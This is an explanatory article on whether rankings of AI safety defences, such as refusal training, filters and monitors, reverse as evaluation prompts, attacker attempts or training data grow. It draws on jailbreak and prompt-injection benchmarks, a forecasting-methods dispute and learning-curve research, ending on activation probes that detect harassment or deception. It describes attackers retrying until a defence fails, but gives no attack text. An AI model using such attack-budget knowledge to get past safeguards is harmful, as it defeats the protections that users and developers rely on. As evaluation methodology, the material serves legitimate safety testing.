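# Do rankings of AI safety interventions change with evaluation sample size?

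## What does it mean for a safety ranking to depend on sample size?

AI developers use safety interventions to keep a system from doing harm, such as training a language model to refuse dangerous requests, placing a filter in front of it, or running a monitor that reads its answers before the user sees them. Evaluators compare these interventions by trying to break them and counting how often the attacks succeed, often on a small set of requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared eight attack methods on 50 requests. A ranking from a test like this depends on sample size if a larger sample would put the same candidates in a different order.

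Suppose an evaluator tests two defences for a chatbot, A and B, by sending the same 50 harmful requests to the chatbot behind each defence, once per request. Ten get past A and 15 get past B, so A ranks first. Whether A would stay first at larger scale depends on what grows. The evaluator could send 5,000 requests instead of 50, an attacker could try each request 100 times instead of once, or the developers could rebuild both defences from ten times as much training data. A might keep its lead under one of these changes and lose it under another.

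Several things have to be true before anyone can rely on the order. The gap of five requests has to reflect a real difference between the defences rather than chance in which 50 requests the evaluator picked. A has to stay ahead when an attacker keeps trying after the first refusal. And if the developers retrain either defence before release, the order has to stay the same after retraining.

### What the test measures

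Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find where it fails. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) notes that red teamers traditionally looked for examples of failure but increasingly report numbers too. The usual number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attacker gets the forbidden behaviour. In the example, the ASR is 20% for Defence A and 30% for Defence B. A lower ASR means a better defence.

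The name is slightly misleading because the ASR normally counts requests, not individual attacks. If an attacker sends one request a hundred times and gets a harmful answer once, that request counts as a full success. An ASR therefore means little unless the evaluator states how many attempts the attacker had per request. ASR@k is the share of requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The evaluator in the example measured ASR@1.

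A judge also has to decide which answers count as harmful. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model. A judge that counts only usable instructions as harmful will give a lower ASR than a rule that counts any answer without the words "I cannot", even when both score the same answers. A comparison of defences A and B therefore needs, at the very least, the same judge for both.

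They also need a baseline, meaning the system without the intervention or a simpler method that the intervention should beat. Defence A stops most of the requests if 45 of the 50 succeed against the unprotected chatbot, but almost none if only 11 do. The baseline must get the same number of attempts as the intervention. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that adding patients would not fix.

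Statistics distinguishes an estimand, the true quantity a test is meant to measure, from an estimate, the number the test produces. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines an estimand as what would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. For Defence A, the estimate is 20%, and the estimand is the probability that a harmful request of the kind attackers will send gets past A in the attempts they have. The claim "A is safer than B" is about the estimands, and the two estimates from those 50 requests are evidence for it.

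An evaluator can still choose how broad a set of questions the result should apply to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's performance on one fixed set of questions from its performance on the larger population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *New Report*, its announcement of that work, that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. If a customer cares about only 50 specific requests, the choice of requests adds no uncertainty. Attackers write their own requests, so an evaluation of safety against them can rarely be limited to a fixed set.

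### Three quantities called sample size

The number of test prompts, m, is how many different requests or scenarios the evaluation contains. Raising m from 50 to 5,000 makes the estimates more precise without changing the estimands, but only if the new requests come from the same population as the old ones. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) makes the general point that when the population is fixed in advance, a different sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but does not automatically change the estimand. An evaluator who starts with 50 requests about fraud and adds 4,950 about weapons has changed the subject of the test as well as its size, and the change of subject may change the order of A and B.

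If the requests do come from one population and A and B still swap places between the small test and the large one, the small test was simply unlucky. Evaluators seldom check for this: *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) put the share of jailbreak papers with relevant statistical tests at about 5%. (A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.)

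The number of attempts per prompt, k, is how many times the attacker tries each request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. The per-prompt success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt on a given request succeeds. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, p is 0.01, so a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but an attacker who makes 90 independent attempts succeeds at least once about 60% of the time.

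Raising k changes the quantity measured. ASR@1 measures how often a single try works, while ASR@100 measures how many requests have at least one successful try in a hundred. Defence A can be better on ASR@1 and Defence B on ASR@100 even if both measurements are correct. This can happen, for example, when A fails occasionally on every request and B fails reliably on a few. A larger m would only make both results more certain.

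Evaluators also repeat prompts to estimate p more precisely. They then average the hundred results for each request instead of checking whether any of them succeeded, and the extra repetitions don't change what is being measured. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in its guidance on capability tests, lists the way of combining repeated trials among the choices that affect what an evaluator measures. With either method, trying 50 requests a hundred times each produces 5,000 answers but still samples only 50 requests. The extra answers provide more detail about those 50 but don't show how well they represent other requests.

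The developer trains an intervention on some number of examples, n. Many interventions are built this way. For example, a filter learns from messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and safety training uses examples of good and bad answers. Raising n changes the method itself, because a filter trained on 500 labelled messages is different from one trained by the same recipe on 50,000, and has a different true ASR. One recipe may produce a better filter than another from 500 examples but a worse one from 50,000. An intervention that learns nothing, such as a fixed list of banned words, doesn't change with n, so it is a natural baseline for the ones that do learn.

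In practice, this difference affects who can answer the question. An evaluator with access to the finished system can send more requests or repeat each one more times, but finding out what a larger n would do requires building the intervention again.

### Curves, advantages and crossings

A ranking at one sample size shows less than a plot of results across many sizes. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines a learning curve as a plot of performance on unseen data against the number of training examples. Ideally, each point is an average over many training sets of that size, because a single set may be unusually good or bad. Many practitioners also use the term for a plot of how a model improves during one training run, but that is a training curve. Its horizontal axis counts passes over the data, and the amount of data can stay the same.

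The counterpart for attempts is the budget curve, which plots ASR@k against k. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this curve, which they call the "success-versus-budget curve", and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) writes ASR@k as ASR@N. The true curve can never fall, since a request that succeeds within ten attempts also counts as a success within a hundred. Learning curves lack this guarantee because some methods get worse with more data.

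A crossing is the sample size at which two curves meet and the ranking reverses. The term applies to k and n because true performance changes with them. The true ASR of each defence does not change with m. The measured ASRs fluctuate around the true values and gradually settle as m grows, so two defences may swap places several times without a crossing in this sense.

Plotting the gap between two methods instead of both curves often helps. An intervention's advantage over its baseline is the baseline's ASR minus the intervention's, so a positive number means the intervention has the lower ASR. In the example, Defence A starts with an advantage of 10 percentage points over Defence B, its baseline. The invented numbers below show three ways this advantage could develop as the sample size grows.

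| Course of A's advantage | 1 attempt: A, B (advantage) | 10 attempts: A, B (advantage) | 100 attempts: A, B (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 20%, 30% (+10) | 35%, 45% (+10) | 50%, 60% (+10) |
| Shrinking | 20%, 30% (+10) | 60%, 66% (+6) | 95%, 96% (+1) |
| Changing sign | 20%, 30% (+10) | 44%, 50% (+6) | 90%, 70% (−20) |

If A's advantage over B is stable, the line stays level above zero, and a small test gives the right order and roughly the right gap. If the advantage shrinks, the line slopes towards zero without crossing it. A is still the better choice, but at a hundred attempts the choice hardly matters because almost every request gets through either defence. If the advantage changes sign, the line crosses zero, and B is the better choice against a persistent attacker.

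The lower two rows have the same advantage as each other at one attempt and again at ten. An evaluator who stopped at ten attempts and looked only at the gap could not tell whether it was narrowing harmlessly or starting to reverse. Telling these cases apart requires more attempts or extrapolation, which means predicting a curve beyond the measured sample sizes.

Some narrowing also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose both defences improve with more training data until A lets through 2% of requests and B lets through 3%. A's advantage has fallen from 10 points to 1, but B still lets through 1.5 times as many requests as A, as it did at the start. The choice of measure cannot reverse the ranking, because the defence with the lower ASR is ahead on both. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares,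 2019) uses the same kind of plot, with n on the horizontal axis, to show that a ranking of forecasting methods reversed as the training data grew.

### Who relies on the ranking

A company that buys a defence chooses it once and then exposes it to attackers for months. If the budget curves of two defences cross at 20 attempts, a buyer who goes by ASR@1 gets the weaker protection against attackers who make more than 20 attempts, as automated attackers will. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset from a public contest in prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email), points out that even two defences with the same success rate differ meaningfully if one takes many more attempts to break.

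Some developers already publish the figures a buyer would need. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, breaks down attack success rates by number of attempts and by whether safeguards were on. Policymakers also read such rates. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) cites falling success rates for prompt injection as a sign of progress.

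The conclusions readers can draw from a safety ranking depend on what it ranks. A ranking of attacks compares methods on the same model and puts the one with the highest attack success rate (ASR) first, which helps a red teamer decide what to try. A ranking of models compares different models under the same attacks and puts the one with the lowest ASR first. The models usually differ in size, training and safeguards all at once, which may not matter to a buyer, who gets all of these together. But a developer who wants to know which safeguard to keep needs a ranking of interventions, where only the protection changes and the underlying model stays the same.

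Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar case. The two are configurations of one model, and Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards for high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Sending both the same requests would test those safeguards, whereas comparing Fable 5.1 with another company's model would mix the safeguards' effect with the products' other differences.

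Evidence about one kind of ranking may not apply to another. If two attacks on an unprotected model trade places after 50 attempts, that shows the number of attempts can change a ranking. Whether Defence A and Defence B would also trade places depends on how each fails on individual requests, which the attack comparison doesn't measure.

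## How did sample size reverse a ranking of forecasting methods?

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales. Forecasters try to predict its next values from its past ones, often with simple statistical formulas. Exponential smoothing, for example, averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, while ARIMA predicts each value from a linear combination of earlier values and earlier errors. Machine learning methods such as neural networks assume less about the pattern and estimate more of it from the data. In 2018, three forecasting researchers compared the two kinds of method and found the statistical ones more accurate. A year later, three other researchers replied that this result held only because the series were so short.

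### The 2018 comparison

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared eight statistical and ten machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 Competition, a forecasting contest whose results appeared in 2000. The researchers fitted each method to all but the last 18 months of each series, then compared its forecasts with the actual values for those months. More than half of the machine learning methods were neural networks. Each machine learning method was trained on one series at a time, so it had roughly a hundred values to learn from.

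For forecasts one month ahead, the six most accurate methods were all statistical. ARIMA had an average percentage error of 7.19%, compared with 8.39% for a basic neural network, one of the best machine learning methods. Even Naive2, a benchmark that repeats the last value with a seasonal adjustment, beat half of the machine learning methods. The statistical methods were also generally more accurate on forecasts up to 18 months ahead.

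The neural network fit its training data more closely than ARIMA did but forecast less accurately. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a flexible method fits noise as well as pattern. Overfitting is more likely with a hundred data points than with a longer series. Makridakis and colleagues wrote that the length of the series "may be a critical factor" and asked for tests on much longer ones.

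### The reply, step by step

Cerqueira and colleagues ran such a test. They reported that the 2018 series had 66 to 144 observations. The longest training series in the original study had 126, which matches the figure of 144 if that figure includes the 18 held-back months. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

For their own experiment they used 90 longer series and cut each to 1,000 observations. The five statistical methods were ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Naive2, Theta (the most accurate method in the M3 Competition) and TBATS, which can handle several overlapping seasonal cycles. The five learners were a rule-based method that applies a different linear formula in different situations, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a Gaussian process, a method that joins straight-line segments, and a regularised linear regression. The experiment then ran as follows:

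1. Fit all ten methods to the first 18 observations of a series.
2. Forecast the next observation with each method and record the error. For the longer horizon, forecast the next 18.
3. Add one true observation to the training data, fit the methods again and make new forecasts.
4. Repeat until the series runs out.
5. At each training size, rank the ten methods from 1 (best) to 10 on every series, then average each method's rank over the 90 series.

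Statisticians call this a prequential procedure, short for "predictive sequential". Each method forecasts an observation before it is added to the training data, so every forecast uses only earlier observations. A series of 1,000 observations gives about 980 rounds of one-step forecasts, which together form a learning curve for each method.

The error measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides a method's average error by the average error of a crude rule on the training data:

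MASE = mean |yₜ − ŷₜ| ÷ mean |yₜ − yₜ₋ₛ|

Here y is the true value, ŷ the forecast and s the length of the season, which is 12 for monthly data. The numerator covers the forecast period. The denominator is the average error from repeating the value from one season earlier, measured on the training data. If a method misses by 30 units on average and repeating last year's value misses by 40, the method's MASE is 0.75. Dividing removes the units, so errors in megawatts and dollars can be compared. In the 2018 comparison, ARIMA had a MASE of 0.89 over 18 months, and the best learner had a MASE of 0.93.

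Some series are still harder to forecast than others after the units are removed. A series that suddenly jumps can produce a MASE many times larger than the rest and dominate an average over 90 series. Ranks prevent this, because the worst a method can do on any series is tenth place. They also discard information, since a method ranks first whether it wins by a small or a large margin.

### What the curves showed

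On one-step forecasts, the statistical methods had better average ranks up to about 144 observations, and the machine learning methods had better ones at larger sizes. At the sample sizes used in the 2018 study, Cerqueira and colleagues found the same order as that study, even though they used different series and mostly different machine learning methods. This agreement at small sizes matters as much as the later reversal, because if the machine learning methods had led from the start, the disagreement between the studies could have come from the choice of data or methods, and sample size would not have explained it.

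The 18-step forecasts gave a weaker result. The statistical methods again did better on short series, but as the series grew, the learners matched them and did not overtake them. ARIMA had the best average rank of the ten methods at 4.77, followed by the rule-based learner at 4.95. Ten equally good methods would each average 5.5, so neither was far ahead of the rest. The usual significance test for average ranks requires a gap of about 1.4 to separate two of ten methods on 90 series. That threshold is too strict here because the test assumes a single ranking per series and these averages are based on many forecasts, but a gap of 0.18 is still small.

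Cerqueira and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the 2018 findings were valid only at an extremely low sample size. Their one-step results support this, but their 18-step results support a milder claim, that the advantage of the statistical methods as a group shrinks to about nothing. The 2022 journal version kept the original claim but had a more modest title, which calls the work a case study.

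Cerqueira and colleagues measured the reversal by training and testing the methods at every size up to 1,000 observations, and left longer series to future work. An analyst who had stopped at 144 observations would have seen the statistical methods ahead or about level. The researchers did not extrapolate the curves from the first 144 observations to check whether they predicted the crossing, so the experiment does not show that the analyst could have foreseen the reversal.

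### How much depends on the counting

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that a comparison of two methods by average rank depends on which other methods are in the pool. Suppose method A beats method B on two series out of three. If they are the only methods, A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If two more methods are added that finish behind both on the first two series but between B and A on the third, A's average becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although the forecasts from A and B are the same as before. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared, such as counting how often each one wins.

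In the forecasting study, Naive2 is the method most likely to distort the comparison between statistical and machine learning methods. It is a weak method, it is classed as statistical, and a longer series does little to improve its forecasts. Suppose it always ranks last and the other nine methods perform equally well, with an average rank of 5. The machine learning group then averages 5 and the statistical group averages 6, entirely because of Naive2.

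A constant handicap of this kind would move the point where the group averages meet, but it could not make the gap between them change with sample size. Naive2 could also change the gap if the other methods improve with more data and overtake it. If it falls from sixth place to ninth, three other methods move up one place each. If those gains are spread evenly over the other nine methods, the gap between the groups shifts by two thirds of a rank in favour of machine learning, even though the order of the nine stays the same. The group curves should therefore be checked again without Naive2, and the curves of individual methods are better evidence than either version.

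The groups are also somewhat arbitrary. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) questions the division into "statistical" and "machine learning" methods. For example, the regularised linear regression in the 2019 study is classed as machine learning, but ARIMA also relies largely on a linear formula in past values. Reclassifying the regression as statistical would change both group averages without changing any forecast. A forecaster has to pick a single method, and the best one on the 18-step forecasts was still statistical, even though the two groups' averages were level.

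The choice of learners also limits the reply. Cerqueira and colleagues tested no neural networks, while the 2018 comparison consisted largely of them. Their study showed that some learners overtake statistical methods on longer series, but it left open whether the networks that lost in 2018 would have done so.

Averages over series can also mislead. *Machine learning methods do have a place in univariate time series forecasting* (Riba, Malan and Mudimu, 2023) criticizes M3's successor, the M4 Competition, on these grounds, because it combined results over 100,000 series. Although the learners catch up on average near 144 observations, they may lead from the start on some series and never catch up on others.

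A method can also have the better average rank but the larger average error. For example, a machine learning method might have a MASE of 0.89 on nine series and 2.00 on a tenth, while a statistical method scores 0.90 on all ten. The machine learning method wins on nine of the ten series, but its average error is about 11% higher. A company that loses money in proportion to its forecasting errors should prefer the statistical method, despite its worse rank. Reports of a reversal in average rank should therefore include a plot of the errors, to show whether the change matters in practice.

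The prequential procedure also confounds training size with calendar time. Methods trained on 100 observations predict an earlier stretch of the series than methods trained on 900. If the later stretches happen to suit flexible methods, the learners will seem to benefit from more data when the test has merely become more favourable to them. Averaging over 90 unrelated series makes this explanation less likely. A cleaner design would have the methods forecast the same final stretch every time and vary only how much history they receive.

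### Later comparisons

Papacharalampous, Tyralis and Koutsoyiannis (2019), in *Comparison of stochastic and machine learning methods for multi-step ahead forecasting*, simulated 48,000 series and trained methods of both kinds on either 90 or 290 values. One neural network was among the least accurate methods when trained on 90 values but did well with 290. Most of the others hardly changed, and the ARIMA-type methods were the most accurate at both lengths.

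The ARIMA models were almost certain to win because the simulated data came from the same family of linear equations that ARIMA assumes. With more data, a flexible method can become as accurate as the correct formula, but on average it cannot be more accurate. It overtakes a simple method only when the data contain structure that the simple method cannot represent. The choice of measure also mattered, because the neural network that became more accurate with 290 values became worse at reproducing how much the series varied.

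Training data can also come from more series, not just longer ones. The simulation study *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) separated the effects of series length and number of series. Models that learn from one series at a time improved only when that series got longer, while global models, which learn from many series together, improved with either longer series or more of them. Consistent with this, *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) reports that a global model based on decision trees won the M5 Competition.

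*Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a reply from the forecasting side. The three researchers who ran the 2018 comparison wrote it with three colleagues, using the same 1,045 series. They do not cite the 2019 study, though they grant that the performance of machine learning "relies heavily on adequate data availability". This time they trained neural networks of four designs across all the series at once and combined 200 of them. The combined networks had an average error of 10.41%, compared with 10.97% for a combination of ARIMA and exponential smoothing.

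The ranking on these series reversed even though none of them became longer. Pooling gave each network far more data than its predecessors had in 2018, but the designs were also new. Combining them accounted for much of the gain, because none of the four designs alone beat plain exponential smoothing on this measure. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these three changes. The gain also required about two weeks of computing time, compared with 78 minutes.

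The combined networks were 8.1% less accurate than the statistical blend one month ahead but 8.4% more accurate 18 months ahead. This reversed the pattern in the 2019 study, where the learners did best at one step. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the training objective explained the difference. They fitted one smoothing method twice, once to minimise its error at one step and once over 18 steps, and each version did better at the range it was fitted for. A result for one horizon may therefore reflect which horizon the methods were fitted for as much as how many observations they had.

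By 2026, machine learning had partly overcome its weakness on short series. Pretrained forecasting models learn from large collections of other series and can then forecast a new one without further training. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared them with classical methods on 30 datasets at six training sizes, from 2% to 100% of the available data. The pretrained models led at every size on 16 of the 30 datasets, so the ranking did not reverse on those. Jerome and Simon recommend pretrained models especially for seasonal data with fewer than 700 training observations, where machine learning used to struggle most.

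*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) comes close to the cleaner design, with a fixed test period and histories of different lengths. On monthly M4 series cut to their last 24 observations, Google's pretrained TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.046, against 1.096 for the best classical method and 1.175 for ARIMA. With 48 observations the best classical method matched TimesFM-3, and with the full history the leading methods were within 2% of one another. Here the classical methods needed more data to catch up. The paper reports no significance test for the gap at 24 observations, and the pretrained models may have seen some of the series before. Even so, the rule that machine learning starts behind and catches up with more data described the methods of 2019, which learned each new series from scratch.

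### What carries over to other fields

A plot of one method's advantage over another against sample size is the most useful thing to borrow. The forecasting dispute suggests that the plot should compare two named methods instead of two groups, show differences in error as well as rank, and keep the test fixed while the training data grow.

The horizontal axis is harder to apply to AI safety evaluations because it showed the number of training observations. Even within forecasting, similar-looking plots can show different quantities on that axis. *QuitoBench* (2026) reports that neural networks trained for the task beat pretrained models by 24.6% with 96 past values as input but lost by 22.0% with 1,024. The ranking reversed as context length increased, which is how much history a model reads when it makes a forecast. This result doesn't measure how much training data a model needs.

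An equivalent experiment on two safety defences would rebuild each defence from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training examples and test every version on the same set of harmful requests.

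## Do learning curves cross in machine learning, and for safety methods trained on data?

Reversals like the one in forecasting also occur elsewhere in machine learning. Researchers have compared learning curves on hundreds of problems other than time series, mostly in classification, which means sorting items into categories such as spam and ordinary mail. The curves often cross when one method is more flexible than the other, but it is hard to predict from small samples where they will cross. There is much less evidence on safety interventions, and most of it concerns one kind, the activation probe.

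### Why two curves cross

A simple method has few quantities to estimate, so it gets close to its best performance with few examples, but no amount of data corrects its wrong assumptions. A flexible method assumes less but overfits small samples, as the neural networks did in the 2018 forecasting comparison. If the flexible method has higher error on small samples and lower error on large ones, the two learning curves must cross.

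Researchers often describe a learning curve with a power law:

error(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples and c is the floor, the error that remains however much data the method gets. The parameter a sets the size of the avoidable error, and b sets how fast that error shrinks as n grows.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two filters for harmful messages, and the error is the share of messages a filter misclassifies. The simple filter has c = 10% and a = 50%, the flexible one has c = 4% and a = 170%, and b is 0.5 for both. These invented values give the following errors.

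| Training examples | Simple filter | Flexible filter | Simple filter's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0% | 21.0% | +6.0 |
| 200 | 13.5% | 16.0% | +2.5 |
| 400 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1,600 | 11.3% | 8.3% | −3.0 |
| 10,000 | 10.5% | 5.7% | −4.8 |

When b is the same for both methods, setting the two formulas equal gives the crossing directly:

n = [(difference in a) ÷ (difference in c)]^(1/b) = (120 ÷ 6)² = 400

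The crossing point is very sensitive to these inputs. If the floors were 3 points apart rather than 6, it would move from 400 examples to 1,600. If instead b were 0.25 rather than 0.5, it would move to 160,000. Small exponents are normal for large neural networks. Viering and Loog cite a study of translation, speech and image recognition that found values of b between 0.07 and 0.35. Two curves may therefore cross in theory, but at a sample size that no developer will ever reach.

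If b differs between the methods, the curves can cross even when their floors are equal. They can also cross twice, so a developer who has seen one reversal can't assume that the new order is final.

### How often curves cross

Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) compared logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, with decision trees, which are more flexible. The learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better on small samples and trees better on large ones. Viering and Loog call this perhaps the most convincing evidence for crossings. They also cite a comparison of logistic regression with the even simpler naive Bayes classifier, in which the curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets.

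Crossing rates above 40% can't be assumed for every pair of methods, because the researchers chose pairs that differed in flexibility, where theory predicts a crossing. But a dataset can also be too small to reveal a crossing that more data would produce. Perlich and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier paper that had found no crossings. A second paper that found no crossings covered only deep learning, and Viering and Loog leave open whether exceptions exist there.

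Which method performs better also depends on the type of problem. Perlich and colleagues found that trees tended to perform better on large samples when the categories were easy to separate, meaning that the best possible method would make few errors. When the categories overlap heavily, flexibility helps a method less.

Mohr and van Rijn (2021) give an extreme case from a dataset of phishing websites in *Fast and Informative Model Selection using Learning Curve Cross-Validation*. One randomised decision tree was the worst of the standard methods when trained on 1,000 examples or fewer, and the best when trained on all 10,000. Phishing detection is close to what a safety filter does, but a single dataset doesn't show how often such large reversals occur.

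The largest recent collection of learning curves is *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of 28 learning methods and 265 datasets. Yan and colleagues used it to test successive halving, a common way to choose a method with less compute. Successive halving trains every candidate on a small sample, drops the worst, trains the rest on more data and repeats until one is left. They ran it on two groups of five methods, one whose curves often cross and one whose curves rarely do.

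In the group whose curves often cross, selection that began with 16 training examples chose a method outside the top two in about 80% of cases. Picking one of the five methods at random would do so only 60% of the time, and noise alone would not explain a result worse than chance. In the other group, selection almost always found the best method or the runner-up. Starting from 59 examples helped the first group considerably, so many of the damaging crossings probably happened at very small sizes. Yan and colleagues chose that group for its crossings, so the 80% describes a bad case rather than a typical one.

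### A crossing measured closely

An apparent crossing can also come from noise in the test. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, largely removed this possibility by testing classifiers that detect cancer in scans of lymph node tissue on 244,912 held-out images. They trained three neural networks on training sets of five sizes and repeated the experiment 50 times with different data. The table shows DenseNet121's lead over the other two in average accuracy.

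| Training examples | DenseNet121's lead over MobileNetV2 (points) | DenseNet121's lead over WideResNet101_2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | +2.6 | +4.4 |
| 80 | +0.8 | +6.7 |
| 240 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 400 | −0.3 | +3.6 |
| 640 | −0.1 (not significant) | +4.0 |

DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 swapped ranks between 80 and 240 examples. The differences on both sides of the crossing were statistically significant, but the reversal was small. By 640 examples the two networks performed about equally, so a hospital that chose the worse one at that sample size would lose almost nothing.

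The usual explanation doesn't fit this pair well, because the network that caught up, MobileNetV2, is the smaller of the two. Both networks were also pretrained on a large collection of other images, and after pretraining, a network's parameter count is a poor predictor of which curve will fall faster.

WideResNet101_2 came last at every training set size, but an analyst who saw only part of its curve could easily have forecast that it would overtake DenseNet121. DenseNet121's lead over it shrank from 6.7 points at 80 training examples to 2.5 at 240. A straight line through those two leads, with training set size on a logarithmic scale, reaches zero at about 470 examples. The measured lead instead grew to 4.0 points at 640.

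Eve and colleagues also compared two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on predicting the star ratings of reviews. BERT's lead in average accuracy fell from 2.9 points with 1,000 training examples to 0.6 with 3,000. At the larger size, XLM-RoBERTa won most individual runs, but occasional training failures pulled its average below BERT's. A developer who trains a model once and one who averages over many runs could therefore disagree about whether the ranking had reversed by 3,000 examples. The forecasting results were also complicated by a difference between rankings by average error and by number of wins.

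### Predicting the rest of a curve

The early parts of learning curves might reveal a later crossing before anyone collects more data. To extrapolate the curves, an analyst trains each method several times at a few small sizes and averages the results. The analyst then chooses a formula, fits c, a and b to the averages, and calculates the error at the larger size. Leaving the largest measured sizes out of the fit lets the analyst check the forecast against them.

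The floor is the hardest part of the curve to estimate, because small samples contain little information about it. Suppose the developer has trained the flexible filter from the earlier example on 50, 100 and 200 examples and measured errors of 28%, 21% and 16%. A curve with no floor, a = 134% and b = 0.40 passes within 0.3 points of all three measurements. It predicts an error of 3.4% at 10,000 examples, but the true figure is 5.7%. The curve still ranks the two filters correctly and places their crossing at about 370 examples, close to the true 400.

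A curve with a floor of 11%, a = 575% and b = 0.88 passes within 1.5 points of the same measurements. A test on 1,000 messages has a standard error of about 1.4 points when the error rate is 28%, so it could not reliably distinguish this curve from the previous one. This curve never crosses the simple filter's curve, because its floor is above the simple filter's 10%. A predicted ranking can be correct even when the predicted error rates are wrong, but only if every plausible floor for one method lies on the same side of the other method's floor.

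The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. An exponential levels off much sooner than a power law, so the two can give similar values at the measured sizes but different predictions about whether the curves will cross later. In the studies that Viering and Loog reviewed, the power law with a floor often fitted best, and it gave the best extrapolations overall in a study of decision trees and logistic regression. In a study of 121 datasets, however, an exponential fitted best on 64 and the power law on only 13. That study scored the formulas on sizes it had already measured, so its results are weak evidence of how well they extrapolate.

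Predicting the order of methods could in principle be easier than predicting their level of performance. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) distinguishes methods that only predict whether a learner will beat a reference score from methods that predict its whole curve. But according to Yan and colleagues, fitted formulas often predict the order no better than choosing the method that leads at the largest sample size measured so far. That choice is right whenever the curves don't cross at larger sizes, so extrapolation can only beat it by correctly predicting late crossings, which are the hardest to predict.

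A more cautious approach is to bound a method's future improvement instead of forecasting it. Most learning curves flatten as the training set grows, so a method will usually improve no faster than it has recently. Suppose a filter's error falls from 30% to 26% as the training set grows from 500 to 1,000 examples. If the curve keeps flattening, another 1,000 examples can reduce the error by at most 8 percentage points, to 18%. The developer can drop this filter if a rival already achieves 15% with 2,000 examples.

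The 2021 method from Mohr and van Rijn works this way. In over 90% of cases, it chose a model that performed within 1.5% of the one full testing chose, and it took about 20% less time on average. But the bound is of little use at sample sizes far from those tested. At 10,000 examples, the same calculation would put the filter's minimum possible error below zero, so it would rule nothing out.

### Curves that worsen or bend

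All of these forecasts assume that more data helps, with diminishing returns. Yan and colleagues found statistically significant violations of this assumption in about 14% of their curves, although up to 5% could be false alarms. The power law fitted these curves much worse, with a typical squared error more than ten times as large, even at the sizes used to fit it. A power law of this form can only fall, so no choice of parameter values could have fixed this.

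*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) describes two ways in which more data can hurt. One is peaking, in which the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. Some linear classifiers peak when the number of training examples is close to the number of features. At that point the classifier depends on many poorly estimated quantities, and small errors in them have large effects. An analyst who stopped measuring while the error was rising would wrongly conclude that the method gets worse with more data.

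In dipping, the error falls at first as training data grows, but later rises and never recovers. This can happen when no setting of the method fits the data well and training optimises something other than the score that evaluators report. More data then brings the method closer to the best setting for training, which may be a bad one for the evaluation. Both conditions can easily hold for a safety filter, since developers usually train it on a standard loss but judge it by how many attacks get through.

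Some methods are much more prone to this than others. When the input features were not rescaled, linear discriminant analysis peaked on about 25% of the datasets that Yan and colleagues tested, while logistic regression, the usual choice for activation probes, peaked on 1.5%. Ensembles of decision trees rarely had these problems. Some of the peaks for neural networks arose because the software left only one or a few examples in the final batch at certain training sizes. It is therefore worth checking the code before attributing a bend in a curve to the data.

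### Activation probes for safety

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that uses these numbers to detect, for example, harassment in a message or deception in the model's own answer. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. But the probe needs labelled examples to train on, so it has a learning curve in the strict sense.

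In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI varied the number of training examples for several kinds of probe. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, and to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used the same test examples for every training size. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example, such as a message containing harassment, higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

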